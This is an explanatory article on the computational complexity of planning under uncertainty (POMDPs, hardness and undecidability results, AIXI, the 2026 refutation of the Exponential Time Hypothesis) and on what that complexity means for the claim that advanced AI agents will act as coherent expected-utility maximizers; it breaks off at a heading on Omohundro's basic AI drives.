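# What the complexity of planning under uncertainty implies for coherent superintelligent agents

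## Planning under uncertainty, expected utility and computational cost

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing a course of action when the effects of actions are partly random and the state of the world is partly hidden. Operations research, control theory, economics and artificial intelligence study it. The usual standard for a good choice is that it has the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that always meets this standard is an expected-utility maximizer.

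According to a well-known argument, very capable AI systems will come to resemble such agents, because inconsistent choices waste resources. Computational limits complicate this prediction. When the state of the world is hidden, every known general method for finding the best plan takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and for some versions no algorithm exists.

### States, signals and beliefs

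The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state that the agent cannot see. The agent picks an action and earns a reward, the state changes at random in a way that depends on the action, and the agent receives a noisy signal of the new state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build the model from these parts:

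- a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations (the possible signals);
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of receiving signal o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value.

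With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% of its undiscounted value. Discounting at this rate is equivalent to assuming that the process has a 5% chance of ending at each step.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future. If the agent can see the state, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent can forget its history. History matters when the agent cannot see the state, because old signals carry information about the current one.

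The belief state condenses that history. It is a probability distribution b over the hidden states, and Bayes' rule updates it in two steps. In the prediction step, the agent pushes the old belief through the transition probabilities of the action it has just taken. In the correction step, it multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce the signal received, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

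b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

Here P(o | a, b) is the overall probability of the signal.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a row of four squares, in which only the third, the goal, looks different. A robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves it west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. Prediction gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The robot does not see the goal, so correction sets the third square's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the robot gives square 4 a probability of 0.736. Both steps matter. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left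 out prediction. Omitting it gives wrong beliefs whenever an action changes the state.

The belief state keeps all the information from the history that an agent needs to choose well. If two histories lead to the same belief with the same number of steps left, the same plans are optimal from then on.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and its value is its expected total reward. The optimal value is the highest that any policy can reach or approach. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, note that over a finite horizon (a finite number of steps) some policy always attains the optimal value, and that randomness does not raise it, because a randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones and cannot beat the best of them. Exact planning means finding a policy that attains the optimal value, while approximate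 planning allows a shortfall of at most some small ε.

### The tiger problem

In the standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

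At first, opening either door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so the agent listens. Suppose it hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, and the correction step raises the belief in "left" to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than listening again for a reward of −1. If the second signal agrees with the first, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about 6.7. If the second signal disagrees, the belief returns to 0.5.

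An agent with one step left should open a door only if its probability p that the door is safe exceeds 0.90, where the expected reward for opening, 10p − 100(1 − p), equals the −1 for listening. With three steps left and no discounting, the optimal expected total reward from a belief of 0.5 is 2.72. The agent first listens twice, for a total reward of −2. With probability 0.745 the two signals agree, and it opens a door for an expected reward of 6.68. If they disagree, it listens again on the last step.

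When the problem repeats without end, the best rule is to keep listening until one side leads by two signals. This takes about 2.7 listens on average and yields a net reward of about 4.0 per door. Waiting for a lead of three raises the net reward to about 5.2 per door, but it takes 4.2 listens, and the reward per step drops from about 1.08 to 0.98. The right amount of caution therefore depends on what else the agent could do with the time, and also on the quality of the signal. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the best rule required a lead of five, and so a larger memory. They point out that the size of a problem's description sets no known limit on how much memory its best policy needs.

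### Why the search explodes

Comparing every policy is infeasible even for the tiger problem. A deterministic policy for ten steps must name an action for each sequence of signals that could precede each step. It need not keep track of the agent's own past actions, because an agent that acts deterministically can work them out from its observations (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*). With two possible signals, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1023 such sequences. With three actions to choose from for each sequence, there are 3^1023 policies, or roughly 10^488. Adding an eleventh step squares the number of policies and then triples it.

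In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), the space needed to write out even a single policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

However, a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. If the agent could see the tiger, there would still be 3^20 policies for ten steps, about 3.5 billion, but the best one would be easy to find. Dynamic programming finds it by starting at the last step, choosing the best action in each state, and working backwards. With two states, three actions and ten steps, it evaluates 60 combinations. According to Dobson and colleagues, planning with a visible state takes time proportional to at most K⁴ when the numbers of states, actions and steps are all at most K.

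The same backward method applies to hidden states if beliefs take the place of states. The value of a belief is then the best, over all actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the beliefs that might follow:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

A planner can't check every belief, because there are infinitely many. Kaelbling and colleagues get around this by using the fact that the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the belief. In a two-state problem, each policy's value is a straight line, and the optimal value is the upper edge of all the lines. A planner can discard any policy whose line never reaches that edge. In the tiger problem with two steps to go, only 5 of the 27 policies remain, and the planner can build the three-step policies from those 5, which leaves 75 candidates instead of 2,187. Such a reduction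 isn't guaranteed, because in principle every policy could be the best one for some belief.

Dobson and colleagues describe two separate obstacles. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon (the curse of history), and the size of a grid fine enough to cover the space of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of states (the curse of dimensionality). The number of states, in turn, often grows exponentially with the length of an ordinary description of the world. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use an office robot described by its location (five possibilities), the tidiness of a laboratory (five levels) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which gives 400 states. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. With 50 such facts there are more than 10^15 states, and an exact belief may need a probability for every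 one.

### What the expected-utility axioms deliver

In a POMDP the rewards are simply part of the problem. Decision theory asks where such numbers could come from, and why an agent should maximize their average instead of, say, guarding against the worst outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities, and imposed four conditions. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), they amount to the following:

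- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and leaving everything else in it alone, does not make that lottery worse.

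Their theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

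Expected utility theory relies heavily on the independence axiom, which people often violate. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no utility function fits both choices. Philosophers still disagree about whether such people are making a mistake.

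Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and used a longer list of conditions on preferences to derive both a utility function and a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs. The sense of coherence relevant to advanced AI is close to the one in Savage's theorem, where an agent's choices and beliefs fit a single utility function and a single probability distribution.

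### Computing expected utility and being describable by it

These theorems concern the pattern of an agent's preferences, not the process that produces them. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximizing expected utility. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* likewise treats maximization as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure for agents to follow.

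The tiger problem shows that an agent can maximize expected utility without calculating it. A device that counts "left" signals against "right" signals and opens a door when the difference reaches two needs only five internal states: level, one ahead on either side, and two ahead on either side. It stores no probabilities and multiplies nothing, yet its behavior is optimal, and an observer could describe it perfectly as an expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs. Conversely, a program may calculate expected utilities at every step and still choose inconsistently if it cuts its search short at different points on different occasions.

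Fitting the description does not settle whether an agent has beliefs and a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports an objection from several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, that any agent that can be represented as maximizing expected utility can also be represented as failing to maximize it, if it is assigned different beliefs. The description also means little until someone specifies what the utility may depend on. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that opens the left-hand door at every step loses 45 per step on average, but it perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards opening left-hand doors.

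Even if an agent can be described as a maximizer, something still has to compute its policy. Kaelbling and colleagues derived the counting rule by a backward calculation whose structure settled only with 56 steps to go. A simple agent can run an optimal policy with little computation if a designer, a training process or natural selection has already done the search, but a search that is infeasible for the agent is infeasible for the designer too. Levine calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation "a serious drawback", since exact Bayesian updating takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

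### Measures of difficulty

Computational complexity theory makes words like "infeasible" precise by studying how the time or memory a problem requires grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Its main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n⁴, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For n = 100, a machine that performs a billion operations per second completes n⁴ operations in a tenth of a second and 2ⁿ operations in about 40 trillion years. If a method takes 2ⁿ operations, a machine a thousand times faster can increase n by only about ten in the same time. Complexity therefore matters for superintelligent agents as much as for existing ones.

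The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as whether a road network connects two towns. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check whether a given assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, though finding such an assignment may be hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, since a program can examine lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Most researchers think that NP is larger than P and that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is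 larger than P.

Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are fast translations of one problem into another that preserve the answer. For example, one can turn any map into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when three colors suffice for the map, so a fast method for solving formulas would also determine whether a map can be colored with three colors. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE does. Exact POMDP planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard. According to *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009), this suggests that it is harder than the hardest problems in NP.

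Some yes-or-no problems are outside all of these classes because they are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Some questions about infinite-horizon POMDPs are also undecidable.

All these labels describe the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast, or correct, on every input, but they do not establish how many inputs are difficult. The tiger problem, for example, is a POMDP, and a five-position counter solves it. Dobson and colleagues observe that people solve many NP-hard problems efficiently in practice, because real problems often have structure that the worst cases lack. It is an open question how much of the world that an advanced AI system would face has such structure.

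Expected-utility theory defines the best plan without regard to how much computation it takes to find it. In the hard cases, neither the agent nor its designers can do that computation, which leaves open the question of what a very capable agent's choices should look like.

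## What has been proved about the difficulty of optimal planning

Complexity theorists measure how hard planning is by studying a yes-or-no question: given a POMDP, a horizon and a number K, does some policy have a value of at least K? Computing the optimal value is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing that value with K gives the answer. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis determined the difficulty of the question for finite horizons in 1987. Later work covers teams of agents, approximate planning, and infinite horizons, for which no general algorithm exists.

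### One agent and a finite horizon

If the agent can see the state, dynamic programming solves the planning problem in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues) reports a 1987 result that the problem is P-complete, meaning it is in P and as hard as any problem there. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) notes that researchers generally doubt that parallel computers can speed up P-complete problems much.

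If the state is hidden, the question is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be answered with a polynomial amount of memory and that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. The theorem applies to POMDPs whose description lists every state and probability, and whose horizon is shorter than the number of states. Restricting the horizon strengthens the hardness result, because it shows that even short-horizon problems are hard. The memory bound depends on the restriction, because a horizon of a trillion steps takes only 13 digits to write down, so an unrestricted horizon could be exponentially longer than the problem's description.

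The part of the result about memory follows from the same kind of search as for the game of Hex. A planner explores the tree of possible actions and signals one branch at a time, so it has to store only the current branch and a running total for each step along it.

The hardness half translates logical formulas into planning problems. Take a formula whose variables come in a fixed order, some introduced by "there is a value" and others by "for every value", followed by a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of conditions such as "x is true" or "y is false", and it holds if at least one of them does. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. The matching POMDP works like a game:

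1. The process picks one clause at random and hides the choice from the agent.
2. It runs through the variables in order. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable. A coin toss sets each "for every" variable, and the agent sees the result.
3. At the end, the agent earns 1 if the values satisfy the hidden clause, and 0 if they don't.

The agent doesn't know which clause counts, so its expected reward is exactly 1 only if it satisfies every clause however the coins fall. It can do that if and only if the formula is true. The state records the hidden clause, the current variable, the last value, and whether the clause already holds, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives fewer than 200,000 states.

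Consider the two clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y", which together require x and y to differ. The statement "for every x there is a y that satisfies both" is true, and in the corresponding game the agent sees the toss for x, picks the opposite value for y, and always earns 1. The statement "there is a y that satisfies both for every x" is false. In that game the agent must pick y before the toss and can expect at most 0.75, because the toss matches its choice half the time, and in half of those cases the hidden clause is the one that fails.

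Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the planning problem remains PSPACE-complete even when actions cannot change the hidden state. The agent's power to change the world therefore adds little to the difficulty, which comes mainly from having to prepare a good response to every sequence of signals while still not knowing some relevant fact.

### Policies too large to write down

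For the tiger problem, a designer can do the search in advance and give the agent a five-position counter. For other POMDPs, the best policy may be too large to store, even if the designer has unlimited computing time to find it.

If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, some POMDPs have no optimal policy that is both small and quick to run, so no amount of design or training could produce one. The hierarchy is a series of problem classes that allow more and more alternations between "there is" and "for every", and most complexity theorists doubt that it collapses. To see why the result holds, suppose that, for every POMDP built from a true formula, some short and fast program could play the game perfectly. A formula with a hundred alternations would then be equivalent to a statement with only one: there is a program that wins for every sequence of coin tosses. Every problem in PSPACE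 would reduce to statements of that form, and the hierarchy would collapse.

Planning can also be hard when the agent sees the current state, because a short description can define a very large number of states. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, describe states by lists of true-or-false facts, where each added fact doubles the number of possible states. Here, deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability is EXP-complete, where EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If the plan has to end after a polynomial number of actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The only plans that work may take exponential space to write down.

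Littman and colleagues therefore look at plans of limited size, and find that even these are hard to evaluate. Their toy example describes a beach by two facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. Digging once and then trying to build twice succeeds with probability 0.5625, slightly worse than trying to build three times, at 0.578. These figures are calculated by tracking the probability of each state after each action, which is easy with two facts but may be infeasible with 50. In general, evaluating a fixed sequence of actions in a compact domain is as hard as determining whether most of the possible assignments satisfy a logical formula. Finding a sequence that works adds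 an NP-style search.

### Several agents with separate signals

Bernstein and colleagues extend the model to two or more agents that share a reward but each see only their own signals, such as soccer-playing robots that can communicate very little during a match. When the horizon is again shorter than the number of states, deciding whether some combination of policies reaches the value K is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

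The result holds even if the agents' signals together always reveal the state. A single agent that received all the signals would then face an ordinary MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time, so dividing the information between two agents is enough to move the problem from P to NEXP.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which consists of a square board, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may be neighbors. The puzzle's description gives the board's side length in binary, so 20 digits are enough for a board with about a trillion squares. In the planning problem, each of two agents privately receives a random location and has to name a tile for it. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square, or incompatible tiles for neighboring squares. Neither knows the other's location, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both answer from the same valid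 tiling of the whole board. A single agent that received both locations could choose two compatible tiles without having a tiling of the whole board.

The difficult part of the proof is keeping the planning problem small, because a process that stored both locations would need a state for every pair of squares. Bernstein and colleagues have the process store only one digit of each location. The agents must then repeat their locations digit by digit, without knowing which digit the process will check, and they are penalized if that digit is wrong.

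The upper bound is easier to prove, because a joint policy is a table of exponential size that a computer can evaluate in exponential time. An AI system made up of many processes that can't share everything they observe would face this version of the problem.

### Settling for nearly optimal plans

An agent might not need the best plan if it could quickly find one that is nearly as good. Lusena and colleagues examine whether this is possible. They define an ε-approximation as a polynomial-time algorithm that, for every POMDP, finds a policy whose value falls short of that of the best policy in a given class by at most a fraction ε. They consider three classes of policies. For finite horizons, a policy's value is its expected total undiscounted reward over as many steps as the POMDP has states.

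| Class of policy | What it can use | Horizon | Is an ε-approximation possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Latest signal | Finite | Not unless P = NP |
| Stationary | Latest signal | Infinite | Not unless P = NP |
| Time-dependent | Latest signal and step number | Finite | Not unless P = NP, even if signals carry no information |
| Time-dependent | Latest signal and step number | Infinite | No algorithm exists, however slow |
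| History-dependent | All signals so far | Finite | Not unless P = PSPACE |

The proof for stationary policies turns 3-SAT into a POMDP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three conditions. At each step, the agent sees the name of a variable and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the current clause, the process moves on to the next clause. If not, it shows the next variable in the same clause, or ends with no reward if none is left. The agent earns 1 for getting through every clause. Under a stationary policy, the agent must give the same answer whenever it sees the same variable, so the policy amounts to an assignment. The best value is therefore 1 if some assignment satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise, and a planner that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum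 would solve 3-SAT. The same construction works for an infinite horizon with discounted rewards, or with average reward if the agent keeps earning 1 per step after it gets through every clause.

An agent with a memory could easily beat this game by changing its answers between rounds, so for time-dependent policies the clauses have to be hidden. In each round, the agent gives a value for every variable without seeing anything, and its values are checked against one randomly chosen clause. The agent earns 1 only if it passes every round. With m clauses and no solution, it passes each round with probability at most 1 − 1/m, so its chance of passing 3m rounds in a row is below 5%. If a solution exists, the agent can raise that chance to 100% by giving the solution every round.

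Choosing the first move of a history-dependent policy that comes within 1% of the optimum can require answering a PSPACE-complete question. A short argument shows this by adding a first move to the game of alternating variables from the 1987 theorem. The agent can decline to play and receive a reward of 1, or it can play, receiving 1,000 if it succeeds and a large penalty if it fails. With 400 clauses and 50 coin tosses, if the formula is false, every policy that plays fails with a probability of at least 1 in 400 × 2^50. A penalty of 400,000 × 2^50, or about 4.5 × 10^20, then makes the expected reward from playing negative. A policy within 1% of the optimum must therefore play if the formula is true and decline if it is false. The argument depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so it would not apply to a planner that could safely ignore such chances.

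Lusena and colleagues also show that restricting an agent's memory does not make planning easy. Their hardness results for stationary policies extend to policies with a fixed amount of memory. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a stationary policy of above-average value. When an MDP has a compact description, finding a policy whose value is within a constant amount of the optimum is EXP-hard, even though the agent can see the state.

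These theorems concern guarantees that cover every POMDP. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms will often find nearly optimal policies, and suggest that testing on examples may be the best way to judge an approximation method.

### Infinite horizons and undecidability

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can determine for every planning problem whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

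The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and reads a string of letters. Each letter moves it from one state to another at random, with fixed probabilities, and it accepts the string if it ends in one of certain states. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. A planner that receives no signals faces the same question. The letters are its actions, the string is its plan, and the acceptance probability is the chance that the plan succeeds.

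A puzzle about matching words shows where the undecidability comes from. The solver is given pairs of binary words, for example (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11), and may use each pair any number of times. The solver must find a sequence of pairs whose first words, joined in order, spell the same string as their second words. In this example, pairs 1, 3, 2, 3, in that order, work because both sides spell 101110011. No algorithm can decide for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

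A finite automaton can turn this puzzle into a probability. At each binary digit, it tosses a coin. On heads it stops, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0; on tails it reads on. Its chance of accepting 101110011 is then exactly the binary fraction 0.101110011. Now let the automaton toss a coin at the start to decide which side to read, and swap acceptance and rejection for the second side. If the two sides give the fractions t and b, the overall chance of acceptance is

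x = 1/2 + (t − b)/2,

which equals 1/2 exactly when the sides match. (A slight change in the coding deals with strings that differ only by zeros at the end.)

We can get a threshold by running two independent copies on the same string and counting a success if the first accepts and the second rejects. If each copy accepts with probability x, the probability of success is x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when x = 1/2. Deciding whether some plan succeeds with probability at least 1/4 therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

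A planner that tolerated small errors would have no difficulty with this construction, because near misses also succeed with a probability close to 1/4. Madani and colleagues state that their results extend to approximation as well, and a stronger construction shows how. The plan is now a step-by-step record of a computer program running until it halts, repeated many times. To check the record, the automaton has to compare numbers of any size. Its finite memory does not allow it to do this directly, but it can compare two numbers a and b by watching for two rare patterns of coin tosses, one with probability (2^(−2ca) + 2^(−2cb))/2 and the other with probability 2^(−c(a+b)), where c is a constant. If a = b, the two patterns are equally likely. If a and b differ, the first is at least 2^(c−1) times as likely as the second, which for c = 11 is about a thousand times.

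When a record contains many comparisons, the automaton checks whether all of them show the first pattern or all of them show the second. The ratios multiply, so a single mismatch makes the first pattern much more likely than the second. Nearly every reading of the record shows neither pattern, but the plan can repeat the record as often as necessary. The automaton waits until it has seen ten patterns, rejects if all ten are the first pattern, and accepts otherwise. It accepts a correct record with probability 1023/1024. If the program never halts, every record that ends in a halt contains an error, so the automaton accepts with probability below 1%.

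The best possible chance of success is thus above 99% or below 1%, depending on whether a program halts. An algorithm that could estimate this chance to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem. A planner can still test longer and longer plans, and will eventually find a good one if one exists. If none exists, it may never find out, because it has no general way to bound what a plan of unlimited length could achieve.

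### What discounting changes

Discounting supplies such a bound. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first N steps can add at most γ^N/(1 − γ) to a policy's value. A planner can ignore them and know how large its error may be. With γ = 0.95, an error of at most 0.1 requires

20 × 0.95^N ≤ 0.1.

For N = 103 the left-hand side is 0.1015, and for N = 104 it is 0.0964, so 104 steps are enough. Each further tenfold reduction in the error adds only about 45 steps.

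Madani and colleagues nevertheless prove that the threshold question is undecidable under discounting, as it is for undiscounted totals, average rewards and the avoidance of certain states. A planner can still confine the optimal value to an ever narrower interval by increasing N. If the value differs from the threshold K, the interval will eventually lie entirely on one side of K, which answers the question. The procedure runs forever only if the value equals K exactly, and no algorithm can identify all of those cases.

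An agent that discounts future rewards loses almost nothing from this kind of undecidability. If it stops computing once the possible error is 0.1, it gives up at most 0.1 in value. Lusena and colleagues likewise note that exact algorithms for infinite horizons may never halt, but that a user can stop them once the policy is within ε of optimal. The entry "uncomputable" in their table cannot apply to planning within a fixed error under discounting. It does apply to an agent that cares only about whether it ever reaches its goal, or about its long-run average reward.

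The discounting agent's difficulty is the amount of computation. With two actions and two signals, 104 steps produce 4^104, or about 4 × 10^62, possible histories. A machine that examined 10^18 of them per second would need about 10^37 years. A single policy, written as a table with an action for every sequence of signals, would have about 2 × 10^31 entries. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, needs 688 steps for the same accuracy, which produce more than 10^414 histories.

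If γ and the permitted error are fixed, this method runs in polynomial time, but its running time grows roughly as the 104th power of the number of actions times the number of signals, which makes it impractical. If γ can come closer to 1 as problems get larger, the number of steps also grows, and the running time becomes exponential. Better algorithms avoid examining every history, as the pruning method for the tiger problem does, and they have guarantees for some easier classes of POMDP.

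### AIXI, an ideal agent in an unknown world

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealized agent that, unlike a POMDP planner, does not know the probabilities that govern its world. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with simpler programs, updates the weights as it observes, and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Researchers have long known that no program can compute AIXI's choices. Leike and Hutter study how uncomputable those choices are.

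Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer cannot even approach it. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer or comes arbitrarily close to it. The user can stop the program at any time and take its current guess, but has no way of knowing whether the guesses have settled.

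AIXI in its original form, with an infinite horizon, does not meet the standard, for two reasons. First, when two actions have equal value, either will do, but it is hard to establish that they are tied. Second, some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, and the original definition counts reward only in futures where the observations never stop. Working out which programs run forever is a version of the halting problem.

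Leike and Hutter deal with ties by accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best, and with the other problem by defining value recursively, one step at a time. Their main positive result is that the resulting agent is limit computable. It is still not computable, at least for some choices of the universal computer that defines AIXI's weights. If the environment is known and computable, however, an ε-optimal agent with discounting is computable, which agrees with the cut-off argument for POMDPs. The need to learn about an arbitrary world therefore makes even near-optimality uncomputable, whereas near-optimal planning in a known world only takes a lot of computation.

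### Which results depend on conjectures

The undecidability theorems and the results on AIXI do not depend on any unproved assumptions. No faster computer, better algorithm or more intelligent designer can get around them. The EXP-hardness of planning with compact descriptions and the NEXP-hardness of planning for several agents also rule out polynomial-time algorithms unconditionally, because P is provably smaller than both EXP and NEXP.

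The PSPACE-hardness of finite-horizon POMDP planning rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from PSPACE, and the NP-hardness results do so only if P differs from NP. Neither has been proved. The PSPACE-hardness result depends on the weaker assumption, because NP lies inside PSPACE, so if P differs from NP it also differs from PSPACE. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out on his blog that P ≠ NP was missing from the 372 results that OpenAI's model produced in October 2026, "surely not for lack of trying", though he counts some of those results among the most important in the field (Aaronson 2026).

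Other theorems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, states ETH as the claim that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. Theorists used ETH to derive specific lower bounds for many other problems, such as finding groups of mutually connected points in a network. In planning, it supported lower bounds for some of the easier classes of POMDP.

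### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with results in mathematics and physics. Its algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses has a solution, and counts the solutions, in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

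The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is what ETH ruled out. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes SETH, the strong version of the hypothesis. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH.

Anthropic independently reached the same conclusion in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. This result also has a computer-checked proof.

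Simpler proofs soon followed. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one by Shiva Kintali, who showed that for every fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn) multiplied by a polynomial. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

The refutation does not affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP, since the new running times still grow far faster than any polynomial. It also does not change what computers can solve today. Even if the constant hidden in OpenAI's exponent were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would fall to n/2 only when n reached 2^256, or about 10^77 variables.

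The real threshold is much higher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider uses OpenAI's parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. He finds that the main version tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

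A method that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985 is therefore faster on any formula that a computer could hold. Its running time grows as about 1.618^n, which for 100 variables is roughly 8 × 10^20 steps, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 for trying every assignment.

Szeider's figures apply to OpenAI's algorithm, and later versions may have lower thresholds. But the new algorithms find and count solutions to formulas in which every variable is quantified by "there is". Finite-horizon POMDP planning corresponds to formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for every", and its PSPACE-completeness does not depend on ETH.

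## The case that highly optimized agents will look like expected-utility maximizers

The prediction that advanced AI will resemble an expected-utility maximizer rests on the idea that conflicting choices waste resources. If they do, whatever makes agents more effective should also tend to make their choices more consistent. This argument does not require the best plans to be easy to find.

### Omohundro's basic AI drives

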